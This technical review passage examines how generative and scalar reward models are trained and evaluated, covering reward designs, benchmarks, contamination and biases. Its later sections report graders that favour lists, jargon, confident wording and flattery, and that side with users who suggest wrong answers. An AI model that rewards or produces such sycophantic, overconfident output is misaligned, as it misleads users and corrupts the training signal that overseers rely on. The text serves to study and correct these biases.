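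It is less clear where the variance grew. Song and colleagues' plot shows the variance of all scores in a batch, which doesn't establish their claim that variance grew within groups, meaning among scores for the same response. The batch variance also grows if scores for chosen responses move towards 10 and scores for rejected ones move towards 0. It would reach 25 if half the scores were 10 and half were 0, even if the grader always gave the same response the same score. Plotting the variance within each group separately from the gap between the groups would show where the growth came from.

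Rewarding a wider gap isn't always harmful. PaTaRM gives a slightly larger reward when the gap exceeds two points, and its training was more stable with this bonus than with a constant reward. The bonus is fixed, so a grader gains nothing from widening the gap further, whereas the Preference reward has no such limit.

### Mean, median and interval

Mean and Median kept the variance lowest and gave the most accurate graders, with Mean slightly ahead. AUC had the second-highest variance, after Preference. Song and colleagues attribute this to noise, because AUC compares each score with individual opposing scores, while Mean and Median compare it with a summary of the whole group.

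Another possible reason is that Mean and Median stop rewarding separation earlier. Like PaTaRM's reward, Mean can give every critique full reward while the two groups of scores still overlap, whereas AUC still rewards separating them further. The lower variance may therefore reflect weaker pressure to separate the scores as well as less noise.

Low variance does not show that a judge is accurate. Whitehouse and colleagues compared the scores of two J1 judges with 8 billion parameters. The pairwise judge used only a few scores and left wider gaps between the scores of correct and incorrect responses than the pointwise judge did. They attribute this to the pairwise judge seeing both responses, which lets it contrast them directly.

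The Interval design had a much lower average reward than the others, which Song and colleagues take as a sign that its useful learning signals were sparse. Its threshold is strict, but a low average reward doesn't by itself mean that there is little to learn from. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which all rewards are equal, whether they are all 1 or all −1. If each critique independently has a 75% chance of earning 1 and otherwise earns −1, about 32% of groups of four have identical rewards. The share is the same if the chances are reversed, although the average reward falls from 0.5 to −0.5.

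*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) proposes a more direct measure for policy training, the share of groups in which every response gets the same reward. It also measures the share of tied pairs within groups. A group with rewards of 0.8 six times, 0.6 once and 0 once has 15 tied pairs out of 28, but it still provides a learning signal. Both measures would work for a grader's critiques. *Fathom-DeepResearch* (2025) reports that groups with identical rewards can make the gradient norm collapse and destabilise training. Its remedy includes removing prompts the model already solves at least 90% of the time.

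The strictness of Interval also depends on the number of critiques. With eight scores instead of four, the limits would lie about 0.8 rather than 1.6 standard deviations from the mean, so the design might do better with larger groups.

### Margins and weak preferences

IRPM's final recipe uses the Mean design with a margin of 0 when people judged one response "better" and 1 when they judged it "much better". In the condolence example, a margin of 1 lowers the average reward from 0.75 to 0 without changing any of the scores.

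Song and colleagues plotted four curves with and without this margin. KL divergence, entropy and critique length all fluctuated less with the margin, and mean reward was also steadier but slightly lower. They tested the effect on accuracy with Qwen3-8B:

| Training | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All preferences | 75.3% | 66.0% | 70.7% |
| Weak preferences removed | 77.5% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
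| Weak preferences removed, with margins | 77.9% | 70.0% | 74.0% |

The margins lowered the reward and raised accuracy by 1.1 points. Most of this gain comes from JudgeBench, where an improvement of 1.7 points is only about six of 350 pairs. The steadier curves are better evidence for the margins than the accuracy gain is.

Removing the weak preferences, those labelled "slightly better" or undecided, added 2.2 points on RM-Bench. This gain is less likely to be chance because RM-Bench has about 4,000 samples. Song and colleagues suggest that the weak labels are noisier. The choice of tests may also matter, because JudgeBench and much of RM-Bench test whether a grader can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, not whether it can predict mild preferences between two good answers.

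### Temperature and group size

The sampling temperature controls how much a grader's critiques vary during training. (It is unrelated to the temperature that rescales a scalar model's scores.) Song and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter grader at four settings:

| Sampling temperature | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 76.0% | 68.1% | 72.1% |
| 0.7 | 77.0% | 68.0% | 72.5% |
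| 1.0 | 77.9% | 70.0% | 74.0% |
| 1.5 | 77.8% | 68.4% | 73.1% |

At a temperature of 1.5, the average reward began below zero and then rose quickly. Song and colleagues interpret this as stronger exploration with more noise. A higher temperature makes scores less consistent and can produce more badly formatted outputs, each of which carries a 0.5-point penalty, so a negative start doesn't mean the grader was worse than chance. Part of the rapid rise may come from the grader learning the format.

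Low temperatures have the opposite problem, because critiques of the same response become too similar to earn different rewards.

The number of critiques per response matters for the same reason. Average accuracy on the two tests was 71.6% with two critiques, 74.0% with four and 73.7% with eight. If each critique has a 75% chance of full reward, about 63% of groups of two have identical rewards, compared with 32% of groups of four and 10% of groups of eight. A larger group also makes the other response's average less noisy, but going from four to eight roughly doubles the computation needed to write critiques and did not improve accuracy.

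### Critique length

Critiques don't always get longer during reinforcement learning. In Whitehouse and colleagues' experiments, most pairwise judges settled at around 500 tokens and the pointwise judge at 300 to 400. They attribute the difference to the pairwise judges' comparisons of the responses.

*JudgeLRM* (2025) reports that outputs grew steadily longer during training, and that the 7-billion-parameter judge produced longer outputs than the 3-billion one. To test whether the extra length helped, its developers added 0.2 to the reward for reasoning longer than 120 tokens and subtracted 1 for reaching the length limit. Results fell by about 3%, so rewarding length directly did not improve judgement, though longer reasoning may still accompany better judgement.

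Length can also grow because the grader stops finishing its critiques. In *MR. Judge* (2025), which trains a judge that reads images as well as text, the reward for correct verdicts rose steadily on validation data while the reward for correct formatting levelled off or fell. Many of the badly formatted outputs repeated themselves or never ended. The developers then gave no reward to any output longer than 1,024 tokens, and the validation reward rose again. Plotting only the total reward could have hidden the problem, because the verdict reward kept rising.

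*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes how training reasoning models with length penalties can cause both output length and accuracy to drop suddenly. A sharp drop in the length of a grader's critiques is therefore a reason to check its accuracy.

Long critiques may also make training noisier. *Think, then Score* (2026), which covers graders for video, argues that the variance of the GRPO gradient grows at least in proportion to the number of tokens. The paper links this to large swings during training in how well its grader predicted human preferences. The proof adds up the contributions of all the tokens, but IRPM's version of GRPO divides each critique's contribution by its length, so the argument doesn't apply to it directly.

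### When reward rises and accuracy does not

According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning may be memorising its training data if its training reward keeps rising while validation results level off or fall. A developer checking a generative grader for this should use the same sampling settings at every checkpoint.

Frequent checkpoints make a temporary fall in accuracy easier to see. IRPM's training takes about 440 updates if its batch size counts pairs, and Song and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 updates. They describe accuracy as stable across several tests, but a curve with only about four points after the start could miss such a fall.

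Raychev and colleagues measured a 4-billion-parameter pairwise judge every 50 steps:

| Training steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59.7% |
| 50 | 61.5% |
| 100 | 64.5% |
| 150 | 68.7% |
| 200 | 71.5% |
| 250 | 79.2% |
| 300 | 82.3% |

The grader's largest gain in accuracy came between steps 200 and 250, so a developer who extrapolated from the first 200 steps would have stopped too early. Accuracy here means how often the grader agreed with a larger judge on pairs of human-written stories. Training a story-writing policy with the step-250 checkpoint gave better results than training it with the more accurate step-300 checkpoint.

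### Self-training without human labels

Mean reward is least informative when the grader supplies its own labels. In the simplest method, a pairwise judge compares two responses several times, the majority verdict becomes the label, and verdicts that match it earn a reward. If five of eight verdicts favour the worse response, training makes that mistake more common. The reward reaches its maximum once all eight verdicts agree, whether they are right or wrong.

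Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, try to prevent this by basing each pair's label on earlier rounds as well as the current one. They add the average of the current verdicts to the average of the earlier labels, counting Response 1 as −1 and Response 2 as 1. Suppose five of eight current verdicts favour Response 1, for an average of −0.25, while the earlier labels average 0.5. The sum is 0.25, so the label still favours Response 2. If the sum is zero, the pair earns no reward. They also add 0.1 to the reward of critiques that match the label and closely resemble the other critiques.

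The table shows average accuracy over five tests for judges based on Qwen3-8B:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with human labels | 72.5% |
| Majority verdicts | 71.7% |
| Majority verdicts with memory | 72.2% |
| Memory and critique reward (ConsistRM) | 73.5% |
| ConsistRM without memory | 70.4% |

Liang and colleagues attribute the small gain from majority verdicts to labels that became increasingly biased late in training. They report that with memory, label accuracy rose from 80.25% at the start to 91.5% after 320 steps. Without memory, ConsistRM did slightly worse than the untrained model and 1.3 points worse than majority verdicts alone. Rewarding critiques for resembling one another may therefore reinforce mistakes unless something else keeps the labels stable, though one run of each version is not enough to establish this.

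Liang and colleagues also tried replacing the critique reward with a reward for the judge's confidence in its own tokens. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed, but on JudgeBench a 4-billion-parameter judge fell from 56.1% to about 50%. They suggest that the judge learned to write confident but wrong critiques that were increasingly alike.

ConsistRM still relied on human labels to select its training data. Liang and colleagues used the labels in HelpSteer3 to remove every pair that the model judged correctly in all eight attempts, which left 12,098 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter judge. The starting label accuracy of 80.25% is surprisingly high after this filtering. If it was measured on the remaining pairs, and the filter started from all 40,476 pairs in the dataset, the untrained model's majority verdicts would have matched about 94% of the human labels in the full dataset. The accuracy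 figures may therefore come from a different set of pairs, which would make them a less direct check on the labels used in training.

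## Testing trained graders against human choices

Accuracy on held-out pairs from the training data shows how well a grader has learned one set of labels. To compare graders trained on different data, researchers use public benchmarks with fixed prompts, responses and labels. Most of these labels come from answer keys, programs, planted errors or other language models, not from the choices of ordinary users.

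### What the benchmarks contain

| Benchmark | Contents | Basis of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 prompts with two responses each: chat, hard chat, safety, reasoning | Earlier preference collections with manual checks; planted errors |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts in six domains, mostly with four responses | A different method for each domain |
| RM-Bench | About 4,000 samples with subtle errors and varied style | Correctness |
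| JudgeBench | 350 hard pairs: knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code | Correctness |
| RMB | More than 18,000 pairs from 49 kinds of situation | GPT-4's ratings |
| PPE, human preference | 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena | Votes by 6,120 users |
| PPE, correctness | 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each | Known answers and programs |

The oldest of these tests comes from *RewardBench* (2024). Many of its response pairs have a built-in difference. For example, one response contains working code and the other has a bug, or one refuses a harmful request and the other complies.

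Malik and colleagues chose a labelling method for each domain of RewardBench 2. Two language models judge factual accuracy, and a response gets a label only if they agree. Programs check whether responses follow precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. In mathematics, a provisional correct answer is chosen by majority vote, and a person verifies every case. The final score gives all six domains equal weight, so each of the 160 precise-instruction prompts counts about three times as much as each of the 495 prompts that test for off-topic answers.

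In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 list five key features of a good answer to each prompt and then rate responses from 14 language models. Three people compared the responses in a random sample of 200 pairs and agreed with GPT-4's labels on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. The same check on RewardBench gave 74.8% for helpfulness and 89.1% for harmlessness. A grader that scores 90% on such helpfulness pairs therefore matches the labels more often than these annotators did.

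*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). Its human-preference part covers 20 popular language models and more than 100 languages. Accuracy excludes comparisons that voters called a tie. Song and colleagues report 10,200 pairs for this part, which is probably the number left after removing ties. If so, more than a third of the votes are left out of the accuracy calculation.

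For the correctness part, one language model answers each prompt 32 times, and the grader has to tell the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. Frick and colleagues generally removed prompts that the model answered correctly less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. They assume that an expert would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one.

### How the scores work

Pairwise accuracy needs a rule for when both responses get the same score. Song and colleagues give half credit. At DeepSeek, Liu and colleagues shuffle the responses and take the first one with the highest score, which gives the same result on average. RMB's formula requires the chosen response to score strictly higher, so a tie counts as a miss.

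How ties are counted hardly affects scalar models, but it matters for generative ones. With one critique per response, IRPM's 32-billion-parameter grader ties on 11.3% of the Arena votes. It scores 64.3% if ties get half credit and 58.7% if they count as misses. With eight critiques, those scores rise to 66.1% and 65.7%. The measured gain from averaging critiques is therefore 1.8 points with half credit and 7 points when ties count as misses.

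RewardBench 2 tests best-of-N selection, usually with one correct response and three incorrect ones, so guessing gives 25%. In RMB, a grader passes a list only if it scores the winner above every loser, and each list has at least two losers. If a grader ranks each pair correctly 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it passes 64% of lists with two losers and 51% of lists with three. On RMB's helpfulness tests, GPT-4o got 81.5% of pairs and 63.9% of lists right.

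PPE also measures how often the grader's top choice is correct as the number of candidates grows from 1 to 32. Comparing this curve with a perfect selector's shows how many good answers the grader misses.

Two scores on the same benchmark may come from different tests. Malik and colleagues tried two prompts for each generative judge and reported the better result. One asked the judge to pick the best of four responses, and the other asked it to rate each response separately. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses only the first. It also omits the domain with several correct answers and sets aside 500 benchmark prompts for development, which leaves 1,263 for testing.

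### High scores and modest agreement with voters

The next table shows results collected by Song and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, along with Hu and colleagues' results for CE-RM. IRPM and CE-RM are the two graders from 2026.

| Grader | Kind | RewardBench | Arena votes (PPE) | Verifiable answers (PPE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 27B (2024) | Scalar | 94.1% | 56.6% | 56.6% |
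| Nemotron-4 Reward, 340B (2024) | Scalar | 92.0% | 59.3% | 60.8% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | Pairwise generative | 86.7% | 67.1% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-BTRM, 27B (2025) | Scalar | 81.7%, probably 87.1% | 68.3% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B (2025) | Generative, sees all responses | 86.0% | 64.7% | 59.8% |
| J1, 32B (2025) | Pairwise generative | 93.6% | 66.8% | 76.8% |
| IRPM, 32B (2026), one critique | Pointwise generative | 87.3% | 64.3% | 70.0% |
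| IRPM, 32B (2026), eight critiques | Pointwise generative | 91.2% | 66.1% | 77.3% |
| CE-RM, 4B (2026), four evaluations | Pointwise generative | 90.0% | – | 75.0% |

Graders that score around 90% on RewardBench agree with 57% to 67% of Arena votes. The highest agreement in the table is 68.3%, and Skywork's 8-billion-parameter V2 model, based on Qwen3, reaches 70.6%.

DeepSeek's scalar model predicts votes better than its other grader, and it probably leads on all three tests in the table. Its published RewardBench score is lower, which would suggest a trade-off, but that score is probably a misprint, and the corrected figure puts the scalar model ahead.

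RewardBench 2 leaves more room for improvement. The top model in Malik and colleagues' results, Skywork's V2 scalar model based on Llama 3.1, scored 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers but only 66.3% on precise instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, scored higher than the Skywork model in mathematics (89.8% against 77.6%) but lower on off-topic answers (80.5%).

### Why the scores differ

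Noise in the votes lowers every grader's score. If each vote matches the majority preference 80% of the time, a grader that sides with the majority 75% of the time scores only 65%. Frick and colleagues also made the comparisons difficult on purpose. They chose models that had already gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback because they expected these models' responses to be harder to tell apart.

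Rankings of whole models support this explanation. A panel of language-model judges matched only 68.6% of individual votes, but its ranking of the 20 models had a correlation of 0.97 with the voters' ranking. Random errors largely cancel when each model takes part in many comparisons. But the high correlation is weak evidence about single responses, because a grader that scored only correctness might produce a similar ranking if stronger models are also more often correct. *CHARM* (2025) reports that reward models tend to give higher scores to models with higher Arena ratings but overrate some of them.

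The ranking of graders changes from one test to another, and noise can't explain the change. GPT-4o scores 7.4 points below the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model on RewardBench but 10.5 points above it on Arena votes. With about 10,000 votes, the sampling error of each score is only about 1 point either way.

Style probably explains part of the disagreement, since correcting for it helped WorldPM predict Arena votes. But it is unlikely to be the Skywork model's main problem, because the model again scores 56.6% on PPE's correctness part, where both responses in a pair come from the same language model and so should differ less in style. The model also does worse on these natural mistakes than on RewardBench.

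The evidence is strongest for the difference between correctness and preference. J1 is 19 points more accurate than GPT-4o on verifiable answers, yet the two agree with voters almost equally often. Averaging eight critiques instead of using one raises IRPM's accuracy by 7.3 points on verifiable answers and by 1.8 points on votes. Better checking of facts and reasoning improves agreement with voters only slightly, perhaps because most Arena conversations don't depend on a checkable answer. For example, only 2,564 of PPE's 16,038 prompts are mathematical. Voters may also miss errors that a grader catches.

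These explanations can all be true at once. Noise and close comparisons account for the generally low agreement, while differences in what the tests measure account for much of the reordering. The data aren't enough to measure the size of each effect, because PPE has neither repeated votes on the same pair nor expert judgements of the voters' conversations.

### Four graders trained on the same data

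Most graders in the table differ in base model, training data and method, so their scores can't show which method is best. Song and colleagues made a more controlled comparison. They trained four graders from Qwen3-32B on the same 21,000 or so pairs from HelpSteer3:

| Training method | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 70.7% | 67.1% | 68.9% |
| Bradley-Terry | 74.3% | 68.9% | 71.6% |
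| Pointwise generative (IRPM) | 79.6% | 74.6% | 77.1% |
| Pairwise generative | 84.3% | 71.1% | 77.7% |

Both generative graders clearly outperform the scalar ones. But without this training, Qwen3-32B already averages 72.9% as a pointwise judge, which is better than the Bradley-Terry model. About a quarter of IRPM's 5.5-point lead was therefore present before it trained on any preference pairs. The base model can reason about a response before scoring it, which a scalar model cannot do.

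The 0.6-point difference between the two generative graders is too small to matter. The pairwise grader scores higher on RM-Bench, and the pointwise grader scores higher on JudgeBench, where its 3.5-point lead amounts to about 12 pairs.

The regression result may understate how well that method can work. HelpSteer3's preference data contain comparisons rather than ratings, so the targets for single responses presumably had to be derived from those comparisons. Song and colleagues also removed weak preferences from the data, which had improved their own method in tests with a smaller model but may not help the scalar models as much.

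RM-Bench and JudgeBench mostly test whether graders detect errors and ignore superficial style. They don't measure how well a grader predicts ordinary users' choices, or its taste in stories, humour and tone. They also don't test whether a score of 7 means the same for two different prompts, although getting comparable scores is the main reason to use regression.

DeepSeek ran a similar comparison and got the opposite result: the scalar grader did better on both votes and verifiable answers. DeepSeek started from Gemma 2, while Song and colleagues started from a newer model that reasons at length before it answers. Written judgements may help only when the base model reasons well enough, though the two studies also differ in training method and data.

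### Contamination

A benchmark overstates a grader's ability if the test material was in the training data for the grader or for the language model it is built on. This can happen by accident. Liu and colleagues found that about 5,000 of the training prompts for Skywork-Reward might overlap with RewardBench. They removed these prompts and report that the scores improved.

RewardBench 2 is a partial check because most of its prompts were new. The original 27-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 75.8% on it and the version trained on the cleaned data scored 75.3%, so the overlap made little difference to performance on other prompts.

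Training data can still resemble a benchmark after copied prompts are removed. Skywork-Reward's training data include polished responses with specific errors, as well as pairs of refusals and compliant answers, and RewardBench contains similar pairs. A grader can learn to recognise such pairs without having seen any of the test prompts, which may be one reason Skywork-Reward does so much better on RewardBench than on PPE.

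The base model may also have memorised answers during its original training, because PPE takes its correctness prompts from well-known public tests such as MMLU-Pro and MATH. It could then recognise a correct response without working through the problem. DeepSeek-GRM becomes far more accurate on these prompts when it is given the answer, so memorised answers could raise scores considerably. They would help less with predicting votes, so they could also widen the gap between the two parts of PPE.

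Researchers have tried several precautions against test contamination. Malik and colleagues took about 70% of their prompts from unreleased conversations and checked them for overlap with 20 common tests of language models. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* uses benchmarks that appeared no more than a month before the base model. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) excludes reward models known to have trained on data similar to its test sets. Frick and colleagues note that they can collect new Arena votes at any time, which also keeps the test current with newer models and changing preferences.

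Later developers can train on a published test, which brings the problem back. A private test set avoids this and can match the grader's intended use more closely.

### Building a private human test set

The prompts should come from the product's recent users, with their consent and without personal information. The responses should come from the models that the grader will judge, and some pairs should come from the same model. Annotators should see each pair in random order and without model names, and be able to declare a tie.

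The number of pairs determines how precisely the team can measure accuracy. For an accuracy *p* on *n* independent pairs, the margin of error at 95% confidence is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

| Number of pairs | Margin at 70% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 200 | ±6.4 points |
| 500 | ±4.0 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 points |
| 4,000 | ±1.4 points |

With 1,000 pairs, a measured accuracy of 70% is consistent with a true accuracy between about 67% and 73%. Halving this margin of error requires four times as many pairs.

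The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. Five pairs from the same prompt often aren't, because one error in interpreting the prompt can make a grader get all five wrong. If the correlation between results on the same prompt is 0.3, 1,000 pairs from 200 prompts are equivalent to about 455 independent pairs, and the margin of error grows to 4.2 points. A team should therefore spend its budget on more prompts before adding pairs to existing ones.

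When two graders judge the same pairs, only the pairs they disagree on affect the comparison. If they disagree on 200 of 1,000 pairs, the margin of error on the difference in their accuracy is about 2.8 points, so a 1-point lead would not be enough to choose between them. The margin would be about 4 points if each grader had its own set of 1,000 pairs.

At least some pairs need labels from several people. If two annotators agree on 74% of these pairs and the grader agrees with each of them on 72%, the grader agrees with people almost as often as they agree with each other, even though 72% looks low next to a RewardBench score.

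It also helps to ask annotators which response in each pair they prefer, and to ask an expert in the subject which is more accurate. If the grader disagrees with a single vote but agrees with a clear majority, that vote was probably noise. If it agrees with the expert but not with the majority, it is rewarding correctness that users overlook or don't value. If it disagrees with both the expert and the majority, the grader is most likely wrong.

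The team should decide how to count the grader's ties before seeing any results, and report the tie rate next to the accuracy. It should also hold back part of the test set until the final decision. If developers keep adjusting a grader after seeing its results on the same 1,000 pairs, they gradually fit it to those pairs, even if they never train it on them.

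## Where the scores depart from human judgement

A grader can disagree with people for three reasons. It may make its own error, preferring the worse of two responses even though people agree on which is better and the training labels reflect this. It may copy a bias from labels that don't represent what people want, for example because another model wrote them. Or people may disagree with each other, in which case any score will disagree with some of them. Better training can reduce the grader's own errors, and better labels can correct a copied bias. When people disagree with each other, the developer has to decide whose preference should count.

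*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang et al., 2026) also separates biases from errors of judgement. A grader that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 has made an error of judgement by failing to check the arithmetic, while one that accepts 0.11 as greater than 0.9 only because the response cites an invented reference work is biased towards apparent authority. The paper's benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, adds one of 12 kinds of irrelevant cue to pairs from HelpSteer3. It counts only pairs that the grader ranked correctly before the change, so that errors of judgement aren't counted as biases.

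### Length and formatting

Suppose that people prefer the longer response in 60% of pairs, and that a grader has learned nothing else about their preferences. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the longer response always scores 0.41 points higher, because sigmoid(0.41) = 0.6. The grader then predicts the 60% rate correctly, but it gives the longer response the higher score in every pair. If the grader also judges content, a shorter response can score higher overall only when its content scores more than 0.41 points above the longer one's. A modest correlation in the labels therefore becomes a stronger one in the grader's choices, even when training works as intended. Length is easier to learn than content, so graders learn it first.

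In 2023, Singhal and colleagues found that reward models' scores were much more strongly related to length than the preference labels were. The longer response was preferred in 56% to 63% of the pairs in their three datasets, a phi coefficient of about 0.11 to 0.26. When their reward models scored eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length was 0.55 to 0.72. The two statistics aren't strictly comparable, but that alone can't explain so large a difference.

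They tried two changes to the training data. The first was to discard pairs until the longer response won as often as the shorter one at each difference in length. The second was to add pairs in which a poor answer to the right prompt is labelled better than a good answer to a different prompt. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs and then the correlation between score and length.

| Training data | Human judgements | Stack Exchange votes | Synthetic dialogues |
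|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Off-topic pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation on two datasets but lowered accuracy by 8 to 9 points. On the synthetic dialogues it hardly changed the correlation, so an imbalance in the labels can't be the only cause there. The off-topic pairs reduced the correlation by a third to a half without lowering accuracy, perhaps because a grader can rank them only by relating the response to the prompt.

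In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared graders with people on pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature. To make each pair, a language model rewrote a response to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so both versions had the same traces of rewriting. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The graders were four scalar models trained on Skywork's preference data and three general-purpose language models acting as judges.

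The scalar graders preferred the version with lists in 89.5% of cases and the wordier version in 60.1%. People mostly shared the preference for lists, and the graders disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. They disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs testing technical jargon. Across all five features in the study, the presence of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the graders' choices and −0.12 with people's.

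The training labels also favoured lists and jargon, but less strongly than the graders did. When only one response in a pair had lists, the labels favoured it in 65.5% of cases. When only one had jargon, they favoured it in 54.4%. Most of the labels in Skywork's data come from other models, although Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the training labels as human. The graders may therefore have learned a slight preference for jargon from other models and amplified it.

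The graders' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% after corrective training on pairs in which the rejected response had an added feature, such as jargon, extra length or lists. Disagreement fell by 17.1 points for jargon but only 3.4 for length. For lists it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the graders had already liked lists about as much as people did.

Overcorrection also appears in published graders. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five scalar models on school mathematics. They compared a wrong answer with a correct one of similar length, and then with a padded version of the correct answer almost three times as long. An older grader, built on the DeBERTa language model, chose the correct answer much more often when it was padded, while several newer graders, trained on data selected to discourage wordiness, chose it less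 often.

Their remedy changes the trained model directly. They average the hidden states of padded answers and of concise ones, and take the difference between the two averages as a direction *p*, scaled to length 1. Removing this direction from a response's hidden state *h* gives

adjusted hidden state = h − (p · h)p

A scalar model's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in *h*, so this has the same effect as removing *p* from the output layer's weights. For the DeBERTa grader, the rank correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. When the five graders scored 64 answers to each of several hundred new prompts, the average size of the correlation within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

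*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits the output weights in a similar way for several attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and emoji. For each new dataset, it uses the responses and their scores to select the edits that matter most, without preference labels. The table shows average accuracy for five scalar graders with this method and with two ways of retraining them.

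| Test | Original | Robust reward model (RRM) retraining | Retraining on rewritten pairs | Edited output weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.7% | 54.5% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 37.0% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 70.5% | 73.9% |

RM-Bench-Hard pairs a plain correct response with an elaborate wrong one, and Arena-StyleConflict consists of Arena pairs in which style conflicts with the vote. On pairs like these, a grader's accuracy improves when it gives style less weight, even if it then gives style too little. Liu and colleagues guard against this by limiting how much each edit may reduce accuracy on ordinary preference pairs. On JudgeBiasBench, RRM retraining worked better than the edits for two of the five graders.

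Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, surveyed 30 published remedies and found none that reported enough evidence to rule this out. In their own experiment, a length penalty shortened a policy's answers but made the policy overconfident. The risk is greater when developers track only one cue. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text separately, which would show some of these shifts.

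Writing a critique before scoring seems to help reward models only a little with style. Song and colleagues' results imply that critiques raised IRPM's accuracy on RM-Bench by about 1 point.

### Fluent, confident and wrong

Preference data contain many pairs in which the better response is also better written, so a grader can do well in training without checking facts. This stops working when errors are planted in well-written responses. The best scalar model on RewardBench 2 catches nearly all responses that ignore the prompt, but errors in relevant, polished responses are harder to detect. The five graders that Liu and colleagues tested on RM-Bench-Hard were barely better than chance.

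Their edits to the output weights gave the graders no new knowledge, yet accuracy on this test rose by 8 points. At least part of the failure was therefore bias, since the graders had detected the errors but given more weight to style. The edited graders still got 39% of the pairs wrong. Many of those mistakes are probably failures to detect the error, which correcting for style can't fix.

The graders also favour confident wording. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers without changing their content. When the correct answer had this phrase, the graders' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five graders preferred the one without the phrase, although a wrong answer does less harm if it admits doubt.

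Removing the direction for hedging reduced the penalty in all five graders and left average accuracy on RewardBench 2 at 70.1%. In a related test, the strength of the edit mattered. Each correct or incorrect answer came with a label of low, medium or high confidence, and a good grader should prefer high confidence only for answers it judges correctly. For Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork's Llama model, removing half left the correlation unchanged, but full removal lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, evidently because confidence carried useful information in that grader.

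Vague responses mislead graders without containing a definite error. When Bharadwaj and colleagues replaced specific statements with many broad ones, scalar graders disagreed with people on more than half of the resulting pairs. Training on counterexamples reduced this disagreement by 22.8 points, the largest improvement for any of the five features they studied.

Critiques help graders more with spotting wrong answers than with judging style, probably because a grader can redo a calculation while writing one. On JudgeBench, critiques added 3.6 points to the accuracy of Song and colleagues' grader. In *Generative Reward Modeling via Synthetic Criteria Preference Learning*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had an untrained pairwise judge apply up to nine written criteria instead of one, which improved its results on reasoning questions by 11.6%. But training the judge on its own critiques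 lowered its accuracy, because nothing checked the steps that led to a correct verdict. Accuracy improved once they kept only critiques that passed consistency checks.

### Agreement with the user

Users are often right, so a response that agrees with them is often better. A grader can learn to reward the agreement itself, especially if annotators liked having their views confirmed.

To measure this, Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to the user's message. They used only questions on which the grader scored the correct answer highest without a suggestion. The table shows how often each grader then favoured the suggested answer.

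| Grader | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen, 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen, 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork V2, Llama, 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Allen AI, Llama, 8B | 58% | nearly 100% |

Ideally, a grader would side with the user 0% of the time when the user is wrong and 100% of the time when the user is right. DeBERTa sided with the user about equally often in both cases. The Allen AI grader almost never contradicted a correct user but sided with a wrong one more than half the time. Both Llama-based graders have 8 billion parameters, so the difference between 31% and 58% must come mainly from their training. The questions have known answers that the graders could identify, so siding with a wrong user is an error by the grader, but we can't tell from these results whether it learned to do this from its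 labels.

Removing a single direction from the hidden states reduced agreement with wrong users, but it also reduced agreement with correct ones or caused other losses. The graders seem to represent "agrees with the user" and "is correct" in overlapping ways, which makes sense if the two usually occurred together in training.

Questions of opinion may have no correct answer to check a grader's scores against. Bharadwaj and colleagues used prompts such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" People preferred the more flattering response about half the time, and the scalar graders scored it higher at a similar rate. But the graders often favoured flattery on different pairs than people did, and disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of all pairs. Training on counterexamples raised the disagreement to 44.4%. Penalising flattery everywhere doesn't teach a grader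 when people find agreement appropriate.

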